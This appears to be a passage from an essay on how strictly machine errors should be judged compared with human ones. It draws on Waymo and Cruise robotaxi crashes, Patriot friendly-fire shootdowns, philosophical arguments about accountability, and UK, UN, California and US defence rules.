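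But banning the cars would mean 20 more deaths a year overall, so a regulator would do better to make approval conditional on reducing the danger to pedestrians. Waymo's published figures show no such shift, since its cars have had fewer injury crashes of every listed type, including those with pedestrians, than expected of human drivers. The risk could still be higher for a small group that the figures do not count separately, such as people in wheelchairs.

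Autonomous weapons raise a harder version of this problem. An army may use them to keep its own soldiers out of danger. If the weapons misidentify targets more often than soldiers would, the risk shifts to civilians, who have no say in the decision. Counting soldiers' and civilians' deaths together could make such a weapon look like an improvement.

### Unproven conditions and private data

A good average safety record gives little evidence about conditions that make up a tiny share of the miles. This justifies caution about those conditions, but not a higher standard everywhere. A regulator can let a company's robotaxis use city streets but not freeways, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did when it restricted Waymo's permits in November 2026.

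Woods's question about the alternative applies here too, because nobody has measured how often human drivers mishandle a police traffic break or a coned-off lane. But human drivers will be on the freeway either way, and a regulator who does not know whether a machine is better or worse there can first require tests with a specialist behind the wheel. Such tests are a small burden compared with a ban that lasts until the machine is perfect, since a company can collect evidence during them.

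The companies also control most of the evidence. IIHS notes that the United States has no national requirement to report driverless mileage, so Waymo's competitors can withhold theirs. Woods himself says that a higher standard for machines may make sense when information about their performance is lacking. But requiring machines to be 90% safer than people, rather than 10%, would not help much if the company chose which figures to publish. Requiring the company to disclose its mileage and failures would address the problem directly.

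Woods welcomes calls for machines to explain their decisions, but points out that this standard is stricter than the one applied to people, who often give no reasons or misleading ones. The stricter standard is reasonable for self-driving cars because the same software error may affect thousands of them, which makes an explanation of it more useful than a driver's account of a single crash. When Waymo explained that a conflict between two rules had caused its school bus fault, regulators learned what to look for in the rest of the fleet.

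He also concedes that people might reasonably resist even a helpful algorithm if depending on it gave its owner too much power. That is a good reason for competition law and public oversight, but a very high safety threshold could make the problem worse if only the richest company could afford to show that it had met it.

### Who answers for a machine's error

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave a different reason for strictness in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, and that nobody could fairly be held responsible when a fully autonomous weapon kills the wrong people. The programmers may have warned of its limits, and a weapon that learns may act in ways they could not foresee. The commander does not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. On this view, using the weapon would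 be wrong even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

One reply, made in War on the Rocks, is that accountability lies with the commander who authorises force before the weapon is deployed. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded town, knowing that it cannot recognise civilians, is reckless in much the same way as one who shells the town.

The reply is weaker when the error was unforeseeable. The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A machine cannot commit a crime, so a prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal. That might be impossible if the weapon had passed realistic tests and the commander had used it as intended.

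Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), deny that this would make the weapon impermissible. They think the main question is whether it distributes risk fairly, and that some autonomous weapons could do so. People already accept something similar in engineering. If a well-built bridge collapses in a storm far worse than any on record, there may be nobody to blame, but that does not mean it was wrong to build it.

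Human decisions do not guarantee accountability either. Captain Rogers gave the order to fire on Flight 655, but the US Navy court-martialled nobody. In the second Patriot shootdown, responsibility was spread among the officer who ordered the launchers to ready status, the crew, the people who trained them, and the Army, whose testers had already seen the system misclassify aircraft. Better records and clearer duties would have helped in that case, whether or not automatic fire was banned.

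Sparrow's argument still has force for anyone who believes that a person must make each decision to kill, because neither compensation nor a low error rate meets that requirement. The argument is much weaker for driverless cars, where the law can make a company pay for the harm its cars cause, whoever was at fault.

### Pressure to fix errors, and the Cruise case

Strict reactions can also make machines safer. Waymo corrected its school bus software and restricted its freeway service after regulators and schools began asking questions, and a company that expects to lose its permit has a strong reason to look for faults. But publicity leads engineers to focus on conspicuous errors, which may not be the ones that injure the most people. A suspension can also make passengers less safe if it puts them back in cars with human drivers who are more dangerous than the machines.

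An accident involving Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, shows how hard it can be to judge whether a stricter reaction to machine errors is reasonable. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its usual rule of pulling out of traffic, dragging the woman about 20 feet under the car.

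A human driver caused the first collision, and an attentive person in the robotaxi's place might also have hit her. The dragging was the robotaxi's error. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, concluded that an attentive driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but the car had no adequate way to detect that this collision was different.

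Cruise representatives met California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department said Cruise showed it video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Cruise hired lawyers to investigate, and they later found that staff had tried to play the whole video and let it "speak for itself", but connection problems had interrupted it and staff had not pointed out the dragging.

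On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing both the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Later measures separated these two grounds more clearly:

- **The error.** In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.
- **The concealment.** In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to federal safety regulators over incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

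A pause until Cruise had changed the software would have been reasonable even if the company had been completely open, because every car could have made the same mistake. The pause could have been short, since the recall came within about five weeks of the crash. Cruise's concealment justified a longer suspension, because the department could no longer rely on the company's account of any other incident. Courts also treat a driver who lies to the police more severely than one who reports a crash, so the longer suspension did not reflect a bias against machines.

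The department learned of the dragging and the omission at about the same time, so how it would have reacted to the dragging alone is uncertain. It had also asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August, after other crashes. The permit loss is therefore poor evidence that regulators will not forgive a single machine error.

### What the rules require

Current rules rarely set a maximum crash rate. They differ in whether they require good results overall or competent behaviour in each situation.

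| Rule | Average safety | Competence in each situation |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Yes, roads must become safer overall | Yes, by comparison with careful and competent drivers |
| UN regulation, 2026 | No fixed crash rate | Yes, by comparison with a competent driver |
| California rules, 2026 | No fixed crash rate | Partly, through a safety case and traffic violations |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | No fixed error rate | Partly, through realistic tests and human judgement |

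Britain's Act comes closest to requiring both. It requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and road safety will be better than it would be without them. "Careful and competent" resembles the test for careless driving in British law, which applies to a particular piece of driving rather than a driver's lifetime average. The standard is also stricter than Waymo's human benchmark, which includes drivers who are drunk or looking at a phone. The Act makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information about safety, the kind of conduct at issue in the Cruise case.

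The UN regulation also uses a competent driver as its standard. Manufacturers must support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and keep monitoring the cars in use. The safety case lets regulators examine rare situations before anyone has been hurt in them, but it can cover only situations that someone has thought of.

California's new rules also require a safety case, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before applying to deploy ordinary cars, a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. These distances are far too short to establish average safety. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. Even a car five times as dangerous would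 have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The test miles can reveal gross faults, but most of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

After deployment, the rules cover many of the errors that crash rates leave out. Police can issue a notice to the company when its car commits a moving violation. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. They must also report mileage, system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck. The California DMV can respond to a particular weakness by limiting a company's fleet size or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, without taking every car off the road.

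The American rule on weapons is more about human control than about how machines compare with humans. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must stop or get further input from its operator. These requirements address unfamiliar situations more directly than an average error rate would.

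Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. A substantial change in the software, the targets or the operating environment requires a new review, which is sensible because a weapon that is reliable in one setting may fail in another. The directive requires testing but not this approval for some human-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot's missile-defence role appears to fit this exemption, although its two friendly-fire shootdowns happened in that role.

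Woods argues that the preference for human judgement is a bias that caps machines at human performance. This overstates what the directive requires, because a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon, without approving each shot. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) makes nearly the opposite criticism, that key terms are ambiguous and officials can waive the senior review. The word "appropriate" can indeed be interpreted in many ways, much as "positive human control" could be by Patriot crews.

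The directive may soon change. According to Gallego, a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and called for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would still prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a bill the same month that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. The 90 days ended in early September, but the 2023 directive still appears to be the latest published version.
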